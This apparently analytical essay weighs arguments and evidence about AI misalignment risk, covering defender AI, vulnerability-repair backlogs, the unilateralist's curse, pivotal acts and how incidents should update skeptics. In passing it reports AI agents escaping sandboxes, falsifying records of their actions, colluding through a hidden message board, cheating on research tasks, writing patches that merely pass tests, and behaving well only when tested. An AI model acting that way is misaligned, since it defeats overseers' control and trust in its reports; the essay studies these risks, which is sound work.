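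In the spending example above, Socher lowers both p, the chance of serious misalignment, and k, the cost of reducing it. He is a skeptic who comes close to dismissing the risk as trivial to prevent, but he expects defenders to do some work. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that many people dismiss existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible, and so overlook that AI will make dangerous technology easier to build. Socher does not overlook this, since he treats the cheap virus as the hardest case he has to answer.

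His point about motives is weaker. The paperclip story also works with an intelligent machine, which could correctly predict that nobody wants more paperclips and keep making them because its goal does not depend on demand. Similarly, o3 could identify what its user intended but did something else. Socher himself describes intelligence as a volume with many dimensions, such as language, vision and social skill, none of which is necessary. He said that his book, *The Eureka Machine* (2026), would explain the idea. On that account, a system could be brilliant at biology and very poor at understanding what people want.

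A better argument is that AI needs people to maintain its servers, but that protects people only while the need lasts. A company that hopes to automate every science would presumably automate server repair eventually.

### Who checks the defender's AI?

Socher's defense works only if the defender's AI is aligned. The defender asks it to find and report every weakness, but a system with its own aims might leave one out, even if it isn't malicious. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were the kind of tool Socher wants defenders to use, and some of them falsified records of their own actions.

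Having several superintelligent systems helps if they fail in different ways. Suppose each of three systems has a 10% chance of concealing a weakness. If their faults are independent, there is a 0.1% chance that all three conceal it. If similar training gave them the same fault, that chance could be as high as 10%. The systems might also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did through their message board.

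Other skeptics argue more broadly that AI could help defend humanity. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* suggests that the usual argument sounds much more plausible with "save humanity" in place of "destroy humanity", since AI could help against many existential threats. It probably could, and that makes AI more worth building, but it doesn't reduce the danger from misalignment. People can use an aligned system against pandemics and still lose control of a misaligned one.

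### Whether repair keeps up with discovery

Even a perfectly honest AI only finds the weaknesses, and somebody still has to fix them. Suppose a system has 10,000 weak points, each costing $1 to find and $1,000 to check and fix. The defender pays $10,000 for discovery and $10 million for repair. If AI makes discovery a hundred times cheaper, the defender saves $9,900. An attacker needs only one unfixed weak point and pays nothing for repairs.

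Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows how large this difference can be in practice. Since April 2026, Anthropic and its partners have used the company's models to look for security flaws in important software, and by November 2 they had found 37,966 possible flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 of these as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers. The count comes from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck, which also found that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since early September but only 15 fixes.

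These numbers make repair look slower than it was. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that Anthropic's dashboard showed that maintainers had released fixes for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, or about 12%. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain its harsh tone. Anthropic calls patches a "lagging indicator" because they take a long time to write. Still, even the more favorable count leaves about seven in eight reported flaws open.

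Human review is the main reason for the delay. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidate flaws, of which staff had reviewed only about 6,000. Maintainers then have to check the reports again. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, went through 34 of the 45 reports he had received from Anthropic. He found that 19 described no vulnerability and confirmed six as minor. AI searches take so little effort that they can also produce many false alarms, which people must then spend time checking.

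AI could in principle write the repairs as well. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under various conditions (*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*). The models seldom closed every route to attack without changing how the program behaved. They often blocked some routes and missed others, or added code that passed the tests without removing the cause. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so this obstacle may not last.

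Socher can also point to cases where defense is doing well, and a backlog of open flaws, though dangerous, does not by itself lead to disaster. Cornelißen's own project used AI to find 120 flaws in 15 open-source projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. His team checked every finding and attached proof before reporting it, which is slow but avoids wasting maintainers' time. Of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

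Software is also an easy case for defenders, because a maintainer can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. A vaccine still needs trials, factories and people willing to take it, however quickly an AI designs it. The number of weaknesses isn't fixed either, since each change to a program can add new ones, and a system that rewrites itself changes all the time. Socher's argument works best when the attackers' AI is no better than the defenders' and repairs are quick. It applies least to misalignment, where the defender's own AI goes wrong.

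### Clune's reasons for building it anyway

By contrast, Jeff Clune, another of Recursive's co-founders, writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he takes the risks of superintelligence "extremely seriously" and has lost sleep over them. He co-wrote an article in *Science* calling on humanity to prioritize AI safety, and has warned that open-ended algorithms carry special risks because they are creative and can surprise the people who run them.

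He gives three reasons for going ahead. He expects the benefits, such as cures for all diseases, to outweigh the risks. He thinks self-improving AI is inevitable, so careful people should be among those building it. And he believes open-ended methods can make AI safer. He and others at the company have worked on programs that automatically search for a model's surprising abilities and failures, so that developers can correct them.

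The claim of inevitability justifies entering the race only if the new company lowers the total risk. Suppose that without Recursive, somebody else would build self-improving AI with a 10% risk of catastrophe. If Recursive enters, it has a 20% chance of building it first, with a 5% risk. If nothing else changes, the total risk falls to 9% (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 10%). But if the added competition makes the others hurry and their risk rises to 12%, the total becomes 10.6%. Recursive lowers the total risk only if the others' risk stays below 11.25%. Clune does not say how he weighs the effect on competitors, which may not be small, since Recursive openly seeks the fastest path to superintelligence.

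Clune also promises to scale up safety work "as needed" as the technology grows more powerful. This is sensible if progress is gradual, but his company is trying to accelerate it. Suppose the company reviews its safeguards once a month. Between reviews, its system would become about 6% more capable if its capability doubled every year, but about 20 times as capable if it doubled every week. At the faster rate, the safeguards may be far out of date before anyone reconsiders them.

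Socher and Clune agree more about safety methods than about how dangerous AI is. Clune's automatic search for failures is a small version of the self-attack that Socher recommends. Socher thinks such methods could bring the risk close to zero, while Clune treats them as one way to reduce a risk that remains serious. They can therefore approve the same safety project for different reasons, and outsiders cannot tell from the project which belief guides the company. Their disagreement would become visible if a test gave a worrying result just before an important training run. Socher, as chief executive, would probably have more say in how the company responded.

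Recursive has said little about its safety practices. On its home page, it promises to "prioritize safety" and to maximize benefits while reducing risks, but the page describes no tests, danger thresholds or rules for stopping an experiment. The company does not appear to have published a safety framework, and the AI Safety Index does not grade it. Recursive is young and has no widely used product, which can partly excuse this, and it may have internal rules. But lack of money is not an excuse, because the $46 million that the worried developer spent in the earlier example would be about 7% of what Recursive had raised by May.

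The company could show that it acts on Socher's argument by attacking its own research system, as he advises defenders to do, and publishing how many weaknesses it found and how many it fixed.

### Who chooses to become a later builder

More companies are entering the field. Fortune (2026) reports that Ineffable Intelligence was incorporated a month before Recursive. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest first funding round ever in Europe. LeCun launched AMI Labs at about the same time with a billion dollars. Together with Recursive, these startups alone raised some $2.8 billion.

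Such founders select themselves, and the people least worried about AI may be the most likely to start a company that builds it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the general problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who have accidentally made a dangerous virus and must each decide whether to publish the discovery. If just one thinks publishing is wise, that scientist will publish, even if all the others disagree. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic scientist, who has probably overestimated the benefits.

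A made-up example shows how quickly this gets worse as the group grows. Suppose building a certain AI would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Each potential builder estimates the value correctly on average, but with random errors (normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1), and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. A single builder then goes ahead 16% of the time. With three builders, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 40%, and with ten it is 82%. The AI almost certainly gets built once enough people are able to build it, even though none of them is reckless or biased.

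Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the judgment of others who could have acted and didn't. That evidence is hard to interpret for AI, because many capable researchers have declined to build superintelligence, but some of them lacked the money, and many others have gone ahead.

Selection can also favor worried people. Clune joined because he was worried and thought the technology would arrive anyway, and similar fears led Musk to help found OpenAI. Investors also influence which projects go ahead, since nobody can train a very large model without them, but they too choose projects they feel hopeful about. Self-selection probably makes builders more optimistic about AI's benefits than other researchers are. It is less clear that it makes them dismissive of the risks, because a person can expect enormous benefits and still be afraid.

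Earlier successes may add to a founder's confidence. Socher recalls that as a student he backed neural networks for language when most of the field was doubtful. Reviewers later rejected his paper on a single model for many language tasks, but researchers who went on to build the GPT models cited it. When he explains his views on superintelligence, he again mentions "a slight contrarian in me". His success with language gives him some reason to trust his own judgment over that of the experts, but it doesn't show that he is right about extinction.

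A developer's clean record can mislead it in the same way. If each new model carried a 5% chance of disaster, a developer would still get through ten models without one about 60% of the time. It might then conclude that its critics had exaggerated the risk, and the developers that had suffered disasters would no longer be around to disagree.

### Why dismissal might fade

By definition, later builders start with more evidence than the first ones had. They can read how OpenAI's agents escaped and what the company's repairs failed to fix, without having to go through a similar incident themselves. This would make them less likely to dismiss misalignment risk, as long as skeptics respond to such evidence at all.

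Safety methods are also getting cheaper to develop, because AI can now do some of the research. Anthropic had a team of AI agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with guidance from a weaker one. Methods are scored by how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and a fully trained strong model they close. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the gap. The agents closed 97% within five days, for about $18,000, but they also cheated in ways the researchers had not expected. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner found that automated researchers could significantly reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery, while largely preserving a model's abilities. Public tests can already measure those faults, so this doesn't show that AI can cheaply fix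 faults that nobody knows how to measure.

Lower safety costs can change what a developer that doubts the risk does, even if its beliefs stay the same. In the spending example, a developer that puts the risk at 0.1% spends nothing when k is $10 million. If k falls to $1 million, its best budget becomes about $2.3 million, which cuts the true risk from 10% to 1%. It would still spend nothing at that lower k if it counted only $500 million of a disaster as its own loss, and a developer that considers misalignment impossible spends nothing at any price. Nielsen also worries that much alignment work speeds progress toward catastrophic abilities, so cheap safety methods may increase the number of builders too.

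Staff carry habits and concerns from one company to the next. Recursive's founders led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, among others, and may have brought those companies' safety practices with them. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, reports that about 1,300 employees have asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. Researchers who feel this way can refuse to work for a careless company. But a startup of 30 people needs far fewer researchers than OpenAI does, so it can fill its team with people who share its founders' outlook.

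Customers put less pressure on a company like Recursive than on one that sells a chatbot or a coding assistant, because a system that does research inside the company can misbehave without annoying anyone outside it. A self-improving system needs huge amounts of computing power, so suppliers could set conditions instead, but Amazon's announcement of its deal with Recursive doesn't mention any.

### The chance that at least one builder is dismissive

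In the earlier example, ten developers each had an independent 10% chance of having a leader who dismisses the risk, so the chance of at least one such leader was about 65%. At the same rate, the chance is 27% for three developers and 96% for 30 (1 − 0.9ⁿ for n developers). Dismissal may never matter if only a few companies can build dangerous AI, but if dozens can, at least one will almost certainly dismiss the risk, even if 90% of developers take it seriously.

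However, builders read the same news and hire from the same companies, so their beliefs are not independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that clear evidence of serious misalignment appears before the later builders begin, and that each builder has a 1% chance of being dismissive if it appears and a 19% chance if it doesn't. The average is still 10%, but the chance that at least one builder is dismissive is lower than if their beliefs were independent.

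| Number of builders | Independent beliefs | Clear evidence appears | No clear evidence appears | Average with shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% | 47% | 25% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 88% | 49% |
| 30 | 96% | 26% | Nearly 100% | 63% |

Shared evidence makes a large difference when there are many builders and hardly any when there are three. With three builders, it also raises the chance that all of them are dismissive from 0.1% to about 0.3%, because a long period without incidents would reassure everyone at once. The evidence could even be misleading, for example if early systems behaved well only because they recognized the tests.

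The 10% figure is itself a guess. Over a third of the researchers in Field's survey said that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. If 35% of builders dismissed the risk, there would be a 73% chance that at least one of three did. With 30 independent builders, that chance would stay below 10% only if fewer than one in 280 builders were dismissive.

### Should the first builders stop the rest?

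Some people conclude from reasoning like this that safe AI in one company's hands would not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that once one developer can build AI powerful enough to destroy the world, several others will be able to do so within a couple of years. He expects at least one of them to be careless, which would be enough to cause the disaster. He concludes that whoever first has a powerful system under control must use it for what he calls a pivotal act, a step drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. His illustration is destroying all the world's graphics chips, which AI developers depend on, though he does not propose this as an actual plan. He also thinks nobody yet knows how to align a system capable of such an act.

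Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives a milder version in *Racing through a minefield* (2022). He also expects some developers to be less cautious than others. Cautious developers could use their safe systems to improve defenses, help others make their AI safe, and support a worldwide effort to detect and stop dangerous projects. Much of this resembles Socher's defense, but Karnofsky does not assume that the defender's AI is safe.

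In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, objects to unilateral plans. He argues that a company that intends to disable its competitors' computers gives them and their governments good reason to fear it and to hurry. Outsiders also find it harder to trust or cooperate with the company. Critch accepts that somebody may have to prevent dangerous AI, but denies that it has to be the company that builds the first safe system. That company could show governments how serious the danger is and provide tools to monitor computing hardware, leaving public authorities to decide whether to stop anyone.

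The unilateralist's curse also supports Critch, because one overconfident developer can carry out a pivotal act alone. If several companies have powerful systems, the company most certain that its own AI is aligned is the most likely to act, and it may have tested that AI badly. Yudkowsky can reply that governments may be too slow or dismiss the danger themselves. That is a strong reason to prepare public authorities early, but it doesn't make the most confident company any more likely to be right about its AI.

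Much of the argument for stopping unsafe builders still holds if dismissal fades. Suppose dismissive builders always build unsafely, and each of 30 builders has a 10% chance of being dismissive and a separate 5% chance of building unsafely for another reason, such as competition. The chance that at least one builds unsafely is then 99%. If none are dismissive, it falls only to 79%. xAI received an F despite Musk's fear of AI, and a later builder with little money and many competitors may cut corners even if it is worried about the risk.

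The way others can deal with these builders changes more. A developer that fears both misalignment and falling behind has reason to accept a limit that also binds its competitors, and it will use safety tools if somebody gives them away. A developer that dismisses the risk sees such a limit as pointless and may not use the tools even when they are free. As dismissal becomes less common, the case for stopping anyone by force weakens, and cheap safety methods and common rules can do more good.

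One dismissive builder among 30 would also be less dangerous if the others already had aligned systems to defend against it. Socher's most doubtful assumption, that an aligned defender exists, would then be true, and the outcome would depend on whether the defenders could fix weaknesses faster than the dismissive builder's AI could exploit them.

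## Whether evidence changes skeptics' minds

Later developers will have seen more incidents than the first ones, but this can make them more careful only if skeptics respond to evidence. Studies of AI experts and forecasters suggest that arguments alone change their minds very little. Incidents might have a larger effect, but only on people who see them as signs of a deeper problem rather than as ordinary bugs.

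### Reading about the danger

Field's survey of AI researchers included an experiment. Participants rated nine statements about AI risk before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. Three were warnings. One by Stuart Russell summarized the fear of misaligned AI, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy dealt mostly with other technologies, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, mentioned neither AGI nor extinction and served as the control.

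Participants became slightly more worried after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. If a person's first and second ratings of a statement correlate at 0.8, which is a guess, an effect would have to be at least 0.6 points on the five-point scale for a comparison of one warning with the WIRED article to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than a third of the gap between academics and safety researchers on whether catastrophic risks are overstated.

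The lack of movement is too uncertain a result to show that experts hold robust, coherent worldviews, though Field thinks it supports that idea. Few people would abandon a worldview after five minutes of reading anyway. The participants' comments are more informative. One complained that a text offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to its extrapolation from past trends. They were objecting to a kind of argument, so they might respond differently to an actual incident.

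### Eight weeks of debate

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study from April and May 2023 that gave two opposing groups much longer to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, recruited 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

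Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The two summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. They also debated in an online forum. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, just after OpenAI released GPT-4, so the skeptics' arguments may have had little to do with it.

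By the end, each group could summarize the other's best arguments, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain why they stayed so far apart. The skeptics thought that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard, and that theories deserve little weight without real examples. The concerned group thought that alignment is a hard problem, that progress is fast, and that companies have reasons to be careless.

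Many of these skeptics did not dismiss the risk. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one wrote. Another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity the same way they would to a 25% chance.

The groups disagreed sharply about timing. Both put the chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic by 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the skeptics gave a similar 30%. If these skeptics came to believe that AI would become the main force within decades, they should by their own reasoning become much more worried about this century.

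### What would move each side, and what has happened

The participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. The table shows how eight of them would affect the median estimates, which started at 0.1% for skeptics and 25% for the concerned group.

| Possible event by 2030 | Skeptics' estimate if it happens | Concerned group's estimate if it happens | Status in December 2026 |
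|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown outside the laboratory | 1% | 25% | Not known to have happened |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 1.3% | 17% | Not known to have happened |
| A developer tries to disable an expensive model after it seeks power | 0.2% | 30% | Debatable |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their own estimates | 0.1% | 6% | Not known to have happened |
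| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 0.1% | 2% | No |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 0.2% | 40% | No |
| An enforced international agreement pauses AI research for six months | 0.09% | 9% | No |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 0.12% | 20% | Yes |

The events that would most alarm the skeptics have therefore not happened, as far as anyone has reported. The July break-in at Hugging Face came closest to the METR finding. OpenAI's agents set up a new message board two days after the company cleared the old one, but continuing to communicate inside a company's systems is much easier than surviving outside them.

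Whether a developer has tried to disable a power-seeking model depends on what counts as disabling and as seeking power. OpenAI paused access to its long-running model after the model got around its sandbox, but later restored access for some employees. The model was trying to finish its task, which some people would not call seeking power. Even if the case counts, the median skeptic had said they would raise their risk estimate only from 0.1% to 0.2%.

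AI has solved new mathematical problems. In November 2026, researchers used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. In 2023, skeptics had put the chance of such progress at 20%, compared with 10% for the concerned group, but neither group thought it would be strong evidence about the danger. New abilities alone are therefore unlikely to settle the dispute.

The METR finding was the crux that would do most to narrow the groups' disagreement, but Rosenberg and colleagues expected it to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair. Most of that would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if METR found nothing by 2030. In one pair, a positive finding would raise the skeptic's estimate only from 0.20% to 0.22% but the concerned participant's from 23% to about 30%, widening their disagreement.

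Some concerned participants said a positive finding would reassure them slightly, because it would mean testers had caught the danger in time. Others thought it would mean dangerous AI was coming sooner. This helps explain why the group's median would stay at 25%.

### Asking the same people again

A single survey cannot show whether anyone has changed their mind. Sandle reports wide support among AI researchers for slowing development, for example, but many of them may have held that view for years. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, avoids this problem by repeatedly surveying the same experts and superforecasters.

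In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its members how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between them. Individually, 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer.

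These superforecasters, the kind of people who made up most of the skeptics in the 2023 study, changed their minds about AI's importance in response to its progress. But someone can think AI will be as important as electricity without thinking it will be dangerous. About 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

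*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of a LEAP survey from May and June 2026. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%. Superforecasters therefore expect serious accidents, whatever they think about extinction. Some panelists argued that such accidents would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything much worse happened. Someone who believes this might not become more worried about a catastrophe after a fatal accident.

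The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The experts put the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. Without assuming either pace, they put it at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These figures include people using AI as a weapon, so they do not isolate the risk from misalignment. The survey closed on June 10, a month before the break-in, so it does not show how the experts reacted to it.

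Progress has since been faster than most of the panel expected. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic.

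In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity, which according to Hadshar involved 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics. The superforecasters expected AI to win its first gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts in 2030, but it reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

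A forecaster who misjudged how fast AI would progress may still be right about the danger it poses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* says that questions settled by 2030 will help show whether people who predict well over five to eight years hold different views on existential risk from those who predict less well.

### How far an incident should move a skeptic

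Probability theory gives a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if misalignment is a serious danger, divided by the chance of seeing it if misalignment is not. The rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A skeptic who thinks there is a 1% chance that misalignment is a serious danger has odds of 1 to 99. If an incident is ten times as likely when the danger is serious as when it is not, the odds become 10 to 99, or about 9%. A skeptic who reads the same incident as an ordinary bug might consider it only 1.2 times as likely, which would raise the 1% to about 1.2%.

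The table also shows how the new belief changes the developer's budget in the earlier spending example, with the other figures unchanged.

| Starting belief | Likelihood ratio | New belief | Safety spending before | Safety spending after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1% | $0 | $23m |
| 1% | 10 | 9% | $23m | $45m |
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.2% | $23m | $25m |
| 25% | 10 | 77% | $55m | $66m |

The skeptic in the first row changes their estimate by less than one percentage point and would still seem unconvinced in an interview, but now has a safety budget for the first time. A worried person's estimate rises 52 points from 25%, yet the company's spending hardly changes. Evidence can therefore widen the gap between two people's estimates in percentage points while making their behavior more similar.

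The skeptics in the 2023 study were willing to update substantially on some evidence. Their median estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% after the METR finding, which implies a likelihood ratio of about ten, but they thought the finding had only a 1% chance of occurring. Anyone whose estimate is 0.1% must expect large changes of mind to be rare. If they thought there was a 50% chance that they would soon believe 1%, their expected future estimate would be at least 0.5%, so their current estimate should already be that high.

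Three independent incidents, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, would raise someone's credence in misalignment risk from 0.1% to about 50%. At a ratio of 1.2, it would take 38 incidents. Incidents with a shared cause count for less. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board twice in July, but both cases were largely the same fault and should not count as two separate pieces of evidence.

Skeptics may also accept that an incident shows misalignment and still doubt that misalignment will lead to catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks five things must go wrong before humanity dies out, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of extinction is then about 0.1%. If an incident proved that one of the five had happened, the development of a system with harmful aims, that chance would rise only to 0.4%. People worried about misalignment can answer that the steps are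 linked, since a system clever enough to hide its aims may also be clever enough to defeat the defenses against it. They also argue that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. A developer setting a safety budget does not have to settle whether AI could kill everyone, because misalignment could do enormous damage short of that.

All of these ratios are guesses. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, argues that single probabilities describe randomness better than ignorance, and that ignorance is the main problem in AI risk. Its example is a die with a star on one side and possibly on up to three others. The chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. Similarly, a skeptic who starts at 1% and can't decide between a ratio of 1.2 and one of 10 should report a range from about 1% to 9%.

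### Evidence that both sides would accept

People often disagree more about how strongly an incident supports the case for misalignment risk than about what happened. LeCun blamed the July break-in on badly designed sandboxes, which implies that it is almost no evidence either way, since leaky sandboxes would let agents out whether or not misalignment was a serious danger. People who stress that about 700 agents joined an attack they recognized as outside their task would treat it as stronger evidence of that danger.

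A test can reduce this disagreement if both sides write down beforehand what they expect. Suppose testers give a model a task it can finish honestly, a clear order to stay inside its sandbox, and a harmless weak point through which it could leave. The skeptic and the worried researcher agree that a basically sound model would use the weak point in 5% of runs and a seriously misaligned one in 50%. If the model uses it in three of ten runs, that result is about 11 times as likely with a misaligned model as with a sound one, so a skeptic who put the chance of serious misalignment at 1% should raise it to about 10%. If the model doesn't use it in any of the ten runs, that result is about 600 times as likely with a sound model, and the worried researcher should be much less worried.

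Agreeing on the rates in advance keeps people from adjusting them to fit the result. Otherwise, a skeptic could decide afterwards that sound models would use the weak point in 30% of runs, and treat the same three cases as mild evidence against danger. The result also means much less if the model recognizes the test, because a misaligned model might then behave perfectly in all ten runs.

The test should also rule out ordinary explanations. Some of OpenAI's agents in July were given exercises with no solution, which gave them an unusual reason to cheat. Skeptics would find it harder to blame the circumstances if models from several companies broke clear rules on solvable tasks and kept doing so after developers had fixed the original weakness. Evidence that a model was pursuing something its training had never rewarded would be stronger still, because a badly designed scoring system could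 not explain it. Both sides would also have to trust the tester. The METR question worked as a shared crux partly because it described actual abilities that an outside group could look for.

Evidence that misalignment risk is low would need the same care. Years without a disaster would be weak evidence if models had few chances to cause one. Worried researchers should move a long way toward the skeptics' view if highly capable agents had many real opportunities to escape supervision and did not take them, and testers had good reason to think the agents did not know anyone was watching.

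### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the Turing Award with LeCun, and both began to express worry publicly in 2023. Hinton left Google that May. He told The New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer thought so. One reason he gave was that copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it at once, which human brains cannot do.

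Bengio signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. That July, he told a US Senate subcommittee that AI with broadly human abilities, which researchers had thought was decades or even centuries away, might arrive within a few years or decades.

Both men gave the speed of progress, rather than a particular case of a model misbehaving, as a main reason for changing their minds. LeCun could see the same progress, but he thinks language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, so he inferred much less from their success about when such AI would arrive. All three understood the technology extremely well, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their disagreement.

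Hinton was 75 and leaving his company, Bengio was a university professor, and LeCun worked for a large developer. These differences fit the idea that a financial stake makes it harder to change one's mind, but LeCun kept his view after leaving Meta, and three people are too few to show a pattern. Hinton and Bengio are also famous examples because they became alarmed, while the six participants who became less worried during the 2023 study got much less attention.

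Mark Zuckerberg, who called doomsday talk about AI irresponsible in 2017, seems to have since changed his mind more than any other head of an AI developer. He did not explain why in detail, so it is hard to say whether he was responding to evidence, his company's new plans or growing public concern.

### Skeptics after the incidents of 2026

In October 2026, three months after the break-in, LeCun still said he had no worries about extinction. He is partly right to blame the break-in on poor security, since better sandboxes might have kept the agents in. But if poor security had been the whole problem, OpenAI's first repair should have worked better. LeCun could reply that the repair was also poor, or that the incident confirms his low opinion of language models but isn't evidence against AI in general.

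Mensch accused his competitors of negligence in September, but did not retract his claim that extreme risks are science fiction. His explanation is still compatible with a ratio above one. If careless companies can lose control of their agents, the danger depends on how many companies will be careless, and Mensch believes some of the richest companies already are.

Neither man's comments show that the incidents changed his view of the risk of catastrophe. Both were speaking to reporters, though, and may have changed their private estimates without saying so. A change from 0.1% to 1% would not show up in most interviews.

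Developers can also change what they do without changing what they believe. Mensch wants companies to contain their agents although he doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe, and someone who blames escapes on weak sandboxes has good reason to build stronger ones. These precautions would also help against serious misalignment, even if the developers taking them think it will never happen. But a developer who thinks a better sandbox will solve the problem has less reason to study why its models try to escape. OpenAI's failed repair in July shows the weakness of that approach.

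### Money and group loyalty

Accepting the risk costs a developer money. In the spending example, a developer that raises its risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% has to find $46 million, and may also have to delay a product. The superforecasters in the 2023 study had little such reason to resist, because they could raise their estimates without paying for any safety work. Their estimates still hardly changed, so skepticism can persist without a financial interest. But the study is weak evidence of how people with billions of dollars at stake respond to evidence, and they may well be harder to persuade.

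The evidence for the influence of groups is better. Of the questions that would be settled by 2030, the most informative for skeptics was whether superforecasters would raise their own estimates, and for the concerned group it was whether leading alignment researchers would lower theirs. If three of the five named researchers halved their estimates, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, but the skeptics' median would not change.

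Skeptical developers may defer to other skeptics out of loyalty, but they may also be reasonably learning from people whose judgment they trust. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely, though their study could not separate the two. In either case, a warning from a respected skeptic could persuade a skeptical developer much more than the same warning from an alignment researcher, which will probably do little.

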